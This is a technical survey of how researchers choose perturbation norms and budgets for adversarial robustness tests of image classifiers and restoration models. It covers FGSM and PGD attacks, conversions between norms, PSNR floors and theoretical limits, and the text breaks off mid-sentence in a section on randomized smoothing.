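# Choosing perturbation norms and budgets for adversarial robustness in image classification and restoration

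## What a robustness test must specify

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, computed to make the model's output as wrong as possible. Researchers use such perturbations to measure adversarial robustness, which is how well a model performs in the worst case instead of on average. To run such a test, they must decide which changes to the input to allow, how large those changes may be, and which error the attack should increase. The early examples and most of the conventions come from work on image classifiers, which assign a picture to a category. Researchers have since applied the tests to image restoration models, which produce a better picture from a degraded one. These models include denoisers, deblurring and super-resolution networks, and networks that turn raw scanner signals into medical images.

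Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that shifting every pixel value by 0.007 could change the answer of GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into categories. That shift, measured on the network's own input scale, is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

In *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Image Denoising*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested the denoiser DnCNN, a common convolutional network, on a standard set of grayscale images. When the images contained random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 15/255, the outputs averaged 32.78 decibels (dB) on PSNR, a quality scale explained below. They then replaced part of the random noise with a computed perturbation, keeping the total noise at the same strength, and the average fell to 26.25 dB. In one image, noise remained on a roof and strange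 contours appeared in the sky.

### Norms, budgets and perturbation sets

Write an image as a list $x$ of $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1 (a colour image has three values per pixel), and the perturbation as a list $\delta$ of the same length. A norm condenses $\delta$ into one number for its size. Four are in common use:

- l0: the number of pixel values that change at all (strictly speaking not a norm, though everyone calls it one)
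- l1: the sum of the absolute changes, $\sum_i |\delta_i|$
- l2: the square root of the sum of squared changes, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$
- l-infinity: the largest single change, $\max_i |\delta_i|$

Dividing the l2 norm by $\sqrt{n}$ gives the root-mean-square (RMS) change, which allows comparison between images of different sizes.

The choice of norm can change which of two perturbations is larger, and by how much. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Shifting one value by 0.5 gives an l2 norm of 0.50, and shifting all of them by 0.01 gives 0.55, so the two perturbations are nearly the same size in l2. The single-value change is fifty times larger in the l-infinity norm but about three thousand times smaller in the l0 norm.

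The perturbation set $\Delta$ contains every change the test allows. It is usually a ball, $\Delta = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$, where $p$ determines the norm and $\varepsilon$ is the budget. For small images, a conventional budget is 8/255 in the l-infinity norm. Most tests also keep the perturbed pixel values between 0 and 1. A tester can add other conditions. For example, Yan and colleagues required the changes to average zero, because adding a constant to a grayscale image only makes it slightly brighter.

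A claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the set of allowed perturbations. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a model claimed to resist l2 perturbations of norm up to 1.5. Finding an l-infinity perturbation of 0.1 that fools the model is useful, but it does not refute the claim. They argue that without a stated set, a robustness claim is either impossible to refute or can be refuted by anyone.

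### Robust risk and the three uses of a loss

Once the set is fixed, the standard measure of worst-case performance is the robust risk. For a classifier $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, images $x$ and correct labels $c$, it is

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), c\big)\right].$$

The maximum picks out the worst allowed perturbation for each image separately, and the expectation then averages over images. A model can therefore have a low robust risk while failing completely on a few images.

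Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built both attack and defence on this formula. Attacking a model means solving the inner maximisation. Adversarial training means choosing $\theta$ to minimise the whole expression. At each step, the trainer finds a high-loss perturbation for every image in the batch, then updates the network on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary data. A classical theorem justifies this update when the loss is smooth and the maximisation is exact. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the paper's experiments.

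A restoration model has no label to compare with. Its input is a measurement

$$y = Ax + z,$$

where $x$ is now the ground truth (the undegraded image), $A$ describes what the camera or scanner does to it, and $z$ is random noise. For denoising $A$ is the identity, so $y$ is just the picture plus noise. For deblurring $A$ is a blur, for super-resolution a blur followed by downsampling, and for accelerated magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) a Fourier transform with most of the frequencies missing. Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, define the robust risk for all of these as

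$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \|f(y+\delta) - x\|_2^2\right].$$

Here $\delta$ perturbs the measured data $y$. In the MRI experiments, this meant perturbing frequencies, although the network's input was an image.

Researchers often write "the loss" without saying whether they mean the quantity the attacker maximises, the quantity training minimises, or the quantity they report.

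| Work | Attacker maximises | Training minimises | Paper reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | cross-entropy | cross-entropy on perturbed images | accuracy |
| Krainovic and colleagues, adversarial training | squared error against ground truth | the same error on perturbed inputs | robust risk in the same error |
| Yan and colleagues | squared error against ground truth | a weighted sum of the ordinary error and the distance between clean and perturbed outputs | PSNR |

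Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. An attack can raise it a lot without changing the predicted category, so maximising it is only a proxy for lowering accuracy. Attacks on restoration models can also use other losses. *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems* (Auras, Gandikota and colleagues, 2024) uses an attack that maximises the distance between the model's outputs for the perturbed and unperturbed inputs, without using the ground truth.

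The usual score for classifiers is robust accuracy, which the public benchmark *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines as the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation in $\Delta$. Computing it exactly is intractable for networks of any useful size, so testers run attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly. Since an attack may miss a perturbation that causes an error, this count can only overstate the true figure. Certification methods supply a proven lower bound, though often a very loose one. In restoration, an attack that stops short of the maximum likewise leads to an underestimate of the robust risk.

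PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is for pixel values between 0 and 1

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error between the output and the ground truth. Ten decibels correspond to a tenfold change in that error. On a single image PSNR falls exactly when squared error rises, so an attack on squared error against the ground truth is also an attack on PSNR. The drop Yan and colleagues measured, from 32.78 to 26.25 dB, is roughly a 4.5-fold increase in squared error. Noise of 15/255 puts the input itself at about 24.6 dB, which means DnCNN improved its input by some 8 dB in the ordinary case and by no more than 1.6 dB under attack.

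### How the attacks work

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues follows from treating the loss as a straight line near the image. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, then a small $\delta$ raises the loss by about $g^\top\delta = \sum_i g_i\delta_i$. Under an l-infinity budget each pixel value may move by up to $\varepsilon$ independently of the rest, so the best choice is to move every one of them the full distance in the direction that raises the loss:

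$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g).$$

The rise is then $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the $|g_i|$, which grows with the number of pixels even though the l-infinity norm stays fixed, so thousands of invisible changes add up to a large change in the output. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels, because the expected value of $g^\top\delta$ is zero.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using FGSM with a budget of 0.25. One network had an error rate of 89.4%. The same kind of network had an error rate of 86.2% after training with random noise of plus or minus 0.25 on each pixel, and 17.9% after training on FGSM examples.

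With an l2 budget the best direction is the gradient itself, rescaled to the allowed length:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) calls the L2 variant of FGSM "Fast Gradient L2". The variant concentrates the change on the pixels with the steepest gradients, whereas FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount.

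A single step is only as good as the straight-line approximation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

1. Start from $\delta^0 = 0$ or from a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient $g^t$ of the attack loss at the currently perturbed input.
3. Move $\delta$ a distance $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest under the chosen norm.
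4. If $\delta$ has left the perturbation set, project it back to the nearest point inside.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps.

For the l-infinity norm the projection clips each pixel's change separately:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g^t),\, -\varepsilon,\, \varepsilon\big).$$

For the l2 norm it shrinks the whole perturbation by a common factor whenever the norm exceeds $\varepsilon$:

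$$u = \delta^t + \alpha\,\frac{g^t}{\|g^t\|_2}, \qquad \delta^{t+1} = \min\!\left(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\|u\|_2}\right) u.$$

The same rules apply to restoration, with $y$ in place of $x$ and an image error as the loss. Krainovic and colleagues set the step size to $\alpha = 2.5\,\varepsilon/N$ for $N$ steps, so that the perturbation can reach the edge of the ball and then move along it.

The extra steps made a large difference for a network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. It classified 87.3% of unperturbed test images correctly. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. A paper that reported only the FGSM result would therefore have overstated the network's robustness by at least ten percentage points. FGSM also worked poorly for training at large budgets,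 where networks learned to handle its narrow range of perturbations but had no resistance to PGD. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM was designed for speed, so these limits are not a fault in the method.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They therefore conjecture that other gradient-based attacks will not find much higher losses, but acknowledge that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

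### Decision boundaries and continuous outputs

A classifier divides the space of images into regions, one per category, and a perturbation either moves an image across a decision boundary between regions or doesn't. A test can therefore report the average distance to the nearest misclassified point instead of using a fixed budget, an alternative that Carlini and colleagues describe. The labels also limit the budget, because the perturbation set should be small enough that the correct label stays correct everywhere in it, a criterion that Croce and colleagues adopt.

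Restoration has no such boundary, as Krainovic and colleagues and Auras and colleagues both stress. The output changes continuously with the input, and the error grows gradually. *RefSR-Adv* (2026) attacks super-resolution networks that draw detail from a second, reference picture. With the budget fixed at 8/255, the attack lowered the output PSNR of one such network, TTSR, from about 25.4 dB to 23.63 after 10 steps, 22.24 after 30, 21.84 after 50 and 21.33 after 100. None of these values marks a point where the network fails. A tester who wants a pass mark has to set it from outside the model, for instance from the smallest loss of detail that would matter to whoever uses the picture.

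The definition of denoising also sets no limit on the perturbation budget. Perturbing a denoiser's input gives $y + \delta = x + (z + \delta)$, which is still the true image $x$ plus noise. The correct output is therefore still $x$ however large $\delta$ becomes, even if the perturbation is too large for a fair test.

A useful number for continuous outputs is the gain, the size of the change in the output divided by the size of the change in the input:

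$$\text{gain} = \frac{\|f(y+\delta) - f(y)\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}.$$

According to Krainovic and colleagues, earlier experiments found that the mean squared effect of adversarial l2 perturbations is roughly proportional to their squared norm in most imaging problems. The gain is therefore roughly constant, which suggests that results at one budget can be used to predict results at nearby budgets. A model's Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on its gain over all inputs and perturbations. Computing the smallest such constant exactly is intractable even for a two-layer network, but a designer can build a model to satisfy a chosen limit. In *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration*, Shukla and Nair (2026) constructed a denoiser with a constant below 1, so its output never changes by more than its input.

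This reduced image quality somewhat. On colour photographs with noise of 15/255, their denoiser reached a PSNR of 32.74 dB, compared with 33.63 dB for DnCNN and 33.85 dB for Restormer, a much larger transformer network. Low gain alone also doesn't make a model good, since a model that returns the same grey picture for every input has a gain of zero. Reports of gain should therefore include PSNR.

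### What the test is for

The right norm and budget depend on the purpose of the test. Carlini and colleagues distinguish three purposes: defending a system against attackers, finding out how a model behaves in the worst case, and measuring how far machine perception is from human perception.

When the goal is defence, the perturbation set should describe what a real attacker can do. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a content filter needs the picture to remain usable but may not care whether the alteration is visible, so a small l-infinity ball describes this attacker poorly. Carlini and colleagues accept that norm-bounded tests match real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails one will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. That inference seems sound for an attacker who can edit the image file, but it is weaker for one who can only put a sticker on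 a road sign and cannot adjust every pixel by a few 255ths.

Worst-case reliability can matter even when there is no attacker. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas an optimised search may find it directly. For this purpose, the perturbation set should cover the disturbances the model could meet in use, and the budget should come from their measured size. Much of the case for testing restoration models is about this kind of reliability. Yan and colleagues cite data storage and transmission, and Shukla and Nair cite sensor noise, optics and compression. A model that withstands every perturbation in the ball will also withstand the natural ones inside it, but a failure may come from a pattern that no sensor would ever produce.

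To compare a model with people, the perturbation set should contain only changes that do not affect human judgement. The norm should therefore follow visual similarity, and the budget should stay below the point where viewers change their answers. Mądry and colleagues chose the l-infinity ball as a stand-in for perceptual similarity and said that better notions were needed. The comparison suits classifiers better than restoration models, because people routinely name objects but do not denoise photographs by eye. The nearest equivalent for a restoration model is to test whether a change that viewers cannot see in the input causes a visible change in the output.

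## Converting budgets between norms and image sizes

Researchers test CIFAR-10 classifiers with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and with an l2 budget of 0.5. The two budgets are in different units, so one cannot tell from the numbers alone which test is harder. One can compare them by how much the loss can rise under each, by whether one perturbation set contains the other, by the mean squared change each allows, or by how often attacks succeed. These methods often give different answers, which also depend on image size.

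### How far a budget can raise the loss

Let $g$ again be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, so that a small perturbation raises the loss by about $g^\top\delta$. Hölder's inequality limits this product:

$$g^\top\delta \le \|g\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1.$$

For every $g$ there is a perturbation that reaches the limit, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} g^\top\delta = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_q.$$

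The q-norm is the dual of the p-norm. To first order, then, the largest loss increase is the budget times the dual norm of the gradient. The best perturbation depends on what each norm charges for a change:

- Under l-infinity, every pixel value has its own allowance, so the best attack is the sign step of FGSM, with a rise of $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$.
- Under l2, the pixel values share an allowance of squared change. Doubling the change to one value doubles its effect but uses four times as much of the allowance. The best attack therefore changes each value in proportion to its slope, which gives the normalised gradient step and a rise of $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$.
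- Under l1, doubling a change costs only twice as much, so spreading brings no benefit. The attacker puts the whole budget on the steepest value, for a rise of $\varepsilon\|g\|_\infty$, and moves on to the next value only when the first reaches 0 or 1.

With two pixel values and a gradient of (3, 4), a budget of 0.01 raises the loss by 0.07 in l-infinity, 0.05 in l2 and 0.04 in l1.

For a linear classifier the calculation is exact. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the distance from an image to the decision boundary as $|w^\top x+b|/\|w\|_q$, where $w$ holds the classifier's weights and $b$ is a constant. For a smooth nonlinear loss, *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the sign step and the normalised gradient step fall short of the true maximum by an amount of order $\varepsilon^2$. *First-order Adversarial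 Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) tested the first-order approximation on CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range. Regardless of how the networks had been trained, their vulnerability to PGD followed their average gradient norm almost exactly. The ten-point gap between FGSM and twenty-step PGD on Mądry and colleagues' network showed that the approximation is less reliable at 8/255, a budget about six times larger.

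An l2 budget and an l-infinity budget do equal first-order damage when

$$\varepsilon_2 = \varepsilon_\infty\,\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixel values in the image (the $n$ of the previous section). The ratio of the two gradient norms is 1 if the loss depends on a single pixel value and $\sqrt{d}$ if it depends equally on all of them. If the gradient's entries followed a normal distribution, the ratio would be about $0.80\sqrt{d}$. The conversion factor therefore depends on the model as well as the norms, and no formula based only on image size can give it exactly.

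### Containment and the PSNR floor

Some comparisons hold for every model. An l-infinity perturbation is longest in l2 when every pixel value moves the full distance, so

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\sqrt{d}.$$

A CIFAR-10 image has $d = 32\times32\times3 = 3{,}072$ values, so an l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an l2 length of up to 1.74. A model that withstands every l2 perturbation of length up to 1.74 must also withstand every l-infinity perturbation of up to 8/255. An l2 ball fits inside this l-infinity ball only if its radius is at most 8/255, or about 0.031. An l2 budget of 0.5 lies between these limits, so neither perturbation set contains the other, and robustness to one does not imply robustness to the other.

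An l2 budget also sets a floor on the PSNR between the perturbed input and the original input (not between a restored image and the ground truth). Kuznetsov, Aistov and Koroteev (2025), in *Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations*, derive the formula for pixel values from 0 to 255. On the 0-to-1 scale it becomes

$$\mathrm{PSNR}\ge 20\log_{10}\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon_2}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \varepsilon_2=\sqrt{d}\cdot10^{-\mathrm{PSNR}/20}$$

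for a tester who wants to choose the floor and work back to the budget. Substituting $\varepsilon_2=\varepsilon_\infty\sqrt{d}$ gives the floor for an l-infinity budget, $20\log_{10}(1/\varepsilon_\infty)$, which does not depend on image size.

| Image | Budget | Largest l2 length | Largest RMS change | PSNR floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $d=3{,}072$ | l-infinity, 8/255 | 1.74 | 8/255 | 30.1 dB |
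| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.3/255 | 40.9 dB |
| ImageNet at 224 by 224, $d=150{,}528$ | l-infinity, 4/255 | 6.09 | 4/255 | 36.1 dB |
| ImageNet at 224 by 224 | l2, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33/255 | 57.8 dB |
| ImageNet at 224 by 224 | l2, 3.5 | 3.50 | 2.3/255 | 40.9 dB |

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that researchers usually crop to 224 by 224 pixels for classification.

Two perturbations with the same PSNR can differ in effect and appearance. Kuznetsov and colleagues used perturbations to raise VMAF, a learned score of video quality. At a PSNR of about 30 dB, their l2 perturbations raised the score more than their l-infinity perturbations did, but left noticeable artefacts.

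### Concentrating the change on a few pixels

The RMS figures in the table describe an l2 perturbation spread evenly over the image. An attacker may instead change only $k$ pixel values by $\varepsilon/\sqrt{k}$ each, or a single value by $\varepsilon$.

An l2 budget of 1.74 is just large enough to turn one CIFAR-10 pixel from black to white in all three colour channels, since $\sqrt{3}\approx1.73$. Shifting every value in the image by 8/255 has the same l2 length, and both changes give a PSNR of 30.1 dB. On a 224 by 224 image, a shift of 4/255 has an l2 length of 6.09, which is enough to turn twelve pixels from black to white. Replacing an l-infinity budget with the smallest l2 ball that contains it therefore allows large changes to a few isolated pixels, which the original budget excluded.

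Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether attacks need this freedom under l1, where they can also either spread or concentrate the perturbation. They kept the l1 budget fixed and capped the change to any single pixel value. In all 18 combinations of attack, dataset and undefended network, a cap of 32/255 or lower preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success rate. The median largest change fell by 80%.

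The median effective support nearly tripled. This quantity, $\|\delta\|_1^2/\|\delta\|_2^2$, equals the number of changed values when all the changes are the same size. For one CIFAR-100 network, a cap of 2/255 did not reduce the success of the strongest attack, even though using the full budget of 4 under that cap means changing at least 510 values. Adversarially trained networks gave more varied results. The budget alone therefore does not show what the successful perturbations looked like, and a paper that uses l1 or l2 should also report the perturbations' largest change or effective support.

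### What happens as images grow

The RMS change allowed by a fixed l2 budget is $\varepsilon/\sqrt{d}$, so it shrinks as the image grows. Going from 32 to 224 pixels a side multiplies $d$ by 49 and divides the RMS change by 7. At 224 pixels, a budget of 0.5 allows an RMS change of about a third of one 8-bit grey level. An attacker whose output must be an 8-bit file could use the whole budget by changing about 11% of the values by one level each. Matching the RMS change that a budget of 0.5 allows on CIFAR-10 requires an l2 budget of 3.5 at 224 pixels.

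Simon-Gabriel and colleagues propose a general rule of this kind,

$$\varepsilon_p=\varepsilon_\infty\,d^{1/p},$$

which holds the typical change per pixel value constant. They show that it also preserves the average ratio of image size to perturbation size, and suggest that it could correspond to a constant threshold of visibility. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, they trained networks with l2 and l-infinity methods over a range of strengths. When they plotted accuracy and vulnerability against the rescaled budget, the curves for the two norms nearly coincided. That supports the rule as a way to match training strengths in l2 and l-infinity at small budgets, but they did not test it for l1.

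The same change per pixel does more damage on larger images, however. Standard initialisation gives each weight a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs, so that signals keep their size from layer to layer. As a result, a typical entry of $g$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$. The l1 norm of the gradient adds up $d$ such entries, so it grows like $\sqrt{d}$, while the l2 norm stays constant. An l-infinity attack with a fixed budget therefore does damage proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, as does an l2 attack with a budget rescaled by the rule. An l2 attack with a fixed budget does about the same damage at every image size.

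Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove this for a wide class of feedforward networks at initialisation, though not for networks with residual connections. To test whether the result holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 pixels a side by copying adjacent pixels, which adds no information. Accuracy on unperturbed images did not change, but the l1 norm of the gradient still grew with $\sqrt{d}$ and the networks became more vulnerable. Adversarial training weakened the effect and removed it at about the strength where accuracy began to fall.

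Real high-resolution photographs gave a more favourable result. On a 12-class set of ImageNet pictures, adversarial training produced a better balance of accuracy and robustness at the full 256 pixels than on reduced copies. A network's robustness at one resolution is thus a poor guide to its robustness at another, even after the tester has converted the budget. The choice between a fixed l2 length and a fixed RMS change depends on what the tester wants to hold constant. Only the fixed RMS change keeps the disturbance to each pixel the same. (Denoising has a further option, which is to scale the budget to the energy of the noise.)

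### Calibration by attack success

A tester can measure which budgets do equal harm instead of converting them by formula. In *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2021) tested an undefended VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. For each norm, they used binary search to find the budget at which accuracy first fell below 1%. These budgets were 0.024 in l-infinity (about 6/255), 0.78 in l2 and 30.5 in l1.

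The containment rule would have converted the l-infinity budget of 0.024 to 1.33 in l2 and 73.7 in l1. The measured budgets are 59% and 41% of those values, as one would expect if the attacks concentrated their changes on the more sensitive pixels. The l2 attack needed only about a third of the squared change that the l-infinity budget allows.

*AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, uses an efficient search for the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds:

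1. Start from 100 in l0, 10 in l1, 1 in l2 or 1/255 in l-infinity.
2. Run the attack. Double the budget if it fails and halve it if it succeeds.
3. Once there is one failing and one successful budget, bisect the interval between them until ten search steps have been used.

This kind of matching makes particular attacks equally successful against a particular model at a chosen level of accuracy. The match can fail if the attacks, the model or the accuracy level changes.

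The choice of attack affects the calibrated budget most clearly in l1. Shirian and colleagues ran a newer attack, APGD-l1, on two undefended CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 4, and it succeeded on 96% and 97% of correctly classified images. Xia and colleagues used plain PGD and needed a budget of 30.5. Their networks and thresholds differ, and the last few percent of images may be much harder to attack, but these differences seem unlikely to explain all of the nearly eightfold gap. Calibrating with a weak attack makes the l1 budget too large, so the l1 test becomes harsher than the l2 and l-infinity tests used alongside it.

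Budgets matched on an undefended model can also differ greatly in effect on a defended one. Xia and colleagues tested five adversarially trained networks at their calibrated budgets, counting an image as robust only if the network classified it correctly under every attack. Across the networks, 56% to 58% of images were robust to the l-infinity attacks, but only 0.7% to 3.6% were robust once the l1 attacks were added. Part of this drop comes from requiring correct classification under every attack, since the most damaging single attack still left at least 40% accuracy. However, the most damaging single l-infinity attack left at least 60%.

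Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that training against one norm also protects against others. Their finding seems to conflict with this result, but they compared l-infinity with l2, at a budget about a fifth as large. An l1 attack exploits the largest entry of the gradient, which can stay large even when the gradient is small on average.

The target accuracy is also a choice. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) sets the l-infinity budget separately for each model so that the best attack leaves about 50% accuracy, because attacks are hard to tell apart when accuracy is near zero or near its unperturbed level. The budgets range from 0.33 for an adversarially trained MNIST network to 0.0006 for an undefended ImageNet network. A budget set for 50% accuracy reflects the typical image, while one set for 1% depends on the few images that are hardest to attack. Per-model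 budgets are useful for comparing attacks but not for ranking models, since each model is tested at a different budget.

Some papers report matching budgets across norms by attack performance but do not describe a search for the matching values. *Tropical Decision Boundaries for Neural Networks Are Robust Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) pairs 4/255 in l-infinity with 0.87 in l2 on CIFAR-10, and 0.1 with 2.8 on MNIST, because the attacks performed similarly. Both l2 values equal $\varepsilon_\infty\sqrt{d}$ to the precision given, so choosing the smallest l2 ball that contains the l-infinity ball would have produced the same numbers. The l1 budgets do not follow this containment rule, which would give 48 on CIFAR-10 instead of the paper's 1.74.

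### Theoretical limits on robustness

A budget can also be so large that no classifier could withstand it. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove such limits for any classifier and any class that contains at most half of all possible images. Fewer than a share $r$ of the images in such a class can be robust to perturbations of size

$$2+\sqrt{\tfrac{d}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{r}} \ \text{ in l0 or l1}, \qquad \sqrt{2\ln\tfrac{2}{r}}+\frac{2\sqrt{d}}{2^b} \ \text{ in l2},$$

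where $b$ is the number of bits per pixel value. (They also give a second l2 limit, which is lower for very large images.) The proof rests on a geometric fact about high-dimensional spaces: most points of any set that fills no more than half the space lie close to its edge.

For $r=1\%$ and 8-bit colour images, the l1 limit is about 92 at CIFAR-10 size and 633 at ImageNet size, and the l2 limits are about 3.7 and 6.3. The l1 limit grows like $\sqrt{d}$, but a budget with a constant change per pixel grows like $d$, so such a budget eventually exceeds the limit as images get larger. The l2 limit falls towards 3.3 at any image size as pixel values become finer. The l1 limit cannot be lowered by more than a constant factor, because a classifier that adds up the pixel values and compares the total with its midpoint achieves robustness of the same order.

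No comparable limit exists for l-infinity. A classifier that checks only whether one chosen pixel value exceeds 0.5 has an output that, for about half of all images of any size, stays the same when each pixel value changes by up to almost 0.25.

These limits are weak evidence about robust accuracy on photographs, because they are computed over every possible arrangement of pixel values, and nearly all of those look like static. The l2 limit of 6.3 therefore does not show that a budget of 4/255, which allows an l2 change of up to 6.09 on ImageNet, is nearly unattainable for real pictures. Dai and Gifford also point out that the limits apply to human vision. A line drawing of a parachute laid over a photograph is a small change in l0 or l1, but it changes what a person sees in the picture, so a classifier that changes its answer at such budgets may be right to do so.

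## Choosing a norm for classifiers

Attacks on classifiers usually bound the perturbation in l-infinity, l2 or l1. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary lp-Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) points out that researchers typically choose a norm without systematically studying how it shapes the perturbations. The early papers did give some reasons for their choices, and later work on proofs of robustness added a technical reason to prefer l2.

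### The original reasons

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label $t$:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+\delta)=t,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n.$$

They solved this approximately by minimising a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the classification loss and searching over the weight. They assumed that a tiny change to a picture does not change what it shows, but gave no argument for measuring the size of the change in l2.

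They reported the results as RMS changes. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the average over 64 images was 0.0065, or about 1.7/255. For one small MNIST network, an average RMS change of 0.058 reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused an error rate of 5%. RMS suits this comparison because, for random noise, it equals the standard deviation.

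Goodfellow and colleagues gave two arguments for the l-infinity norm. First, an 8-bit image file discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, so a classifier has no good reason to change its answer when every pixel value changes by less than that. The l-infinity norm expresses this condition because it limits the change to each value separately. Second, many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output of a nearly linear network, which is also the reasoning behind FGSM.

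The linear argument explains why small l-infinity perturbations are dangerous, but only the precision argument gives a reason why a classifier should ignore them. The precision argument covers budgets only up to about one grey level, so it cannot justify 8/255. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves justified their MNIST budget of 0.25 differently, arguing that the pixels are essentially ink or no ink and that people can still read the digits after such changes. This argument relies on human legibility, which the l-infinity norm does not measure directly.

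*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the precision argument "reasonable but arbitrary", because people also respond to how many pixels have changed. The paper uses the l2 norm so that the perturbation follows the gradient, but otherwise treats the choice of norm as having little practical importance.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, defended l-infinity by measuring distances between MNIST digits. Excluding the 1s, many of which look like 7s, the closest pair of different digits in l1 was a 7 and a 9. They were 19.9 apart in l1, 3.21 in l2 and 0.996 in l-infinity, which is the largest single-pixel difference. Shifting all 784 pixels of the 7 by 0.3, a common l-infinity budget for MNIST, would give an l1 norm of 235 and an l2 norm of 8.4. An l1 or l2 ball large enough to allow this shift would therefore also contain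 the 9, whereas the l-infinity ball of radius 0.3 does not.

The example probably makes l-infinity look better than it is, because MNIST strokes are nearly black and white, and images of different digits almost always differ by close to 1 in at least one pixel. Goodfellow also notes that l0 and l1 can do better in other examples.

The l0 norm describes an attacker who can change a few pixels by any amount, as with a small sticker. Carlini and colleagues also recommend considering it for tasks with binary features. The l1 norm limits the total change but lets the attacker concentrate it in a few pixels.

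An l1 test needs its own attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) lists a different leading attack for each norm: iterated FGSM for l-infinity, Carlini and Wagner's attack for l2, and an elastic-net attack called EAD for l1. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, explain why ordinary PGD does badly in l1. The steepest step changes only one pixel value, so a hundred steps change at most a hundred values. Their own attack, SLIDE, works as follows:

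1. Compute the gradient and keep only the entries above a chosen percentile in magnitude.
2. Drop any entry whose pixel is already at 0 or 1 and cannot move further.
3. Move the remaining values by equal amounts in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the perturbation back onto the l1 ball.

SLIDE did about as well as EAD with less computation. High l1 accuracy is therefore weak evidence of robustness when a paper used only standard PGD.

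### Randomised smoothing and the l2 norm

Certification, which proves that no allowed perturbation can change the answer, gives a different reason for choosing l2. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier $f$ and build a smoothed classifier $g$. To classify an image, $g$ adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ many times and returns the category that $f$ gives most often. Suppose $f$ returns the top category with probability at least $p_A$ and every other category with probability at most $p_B$. Then the answer of $g$ stays the same for every perturbation with an l2 norm below

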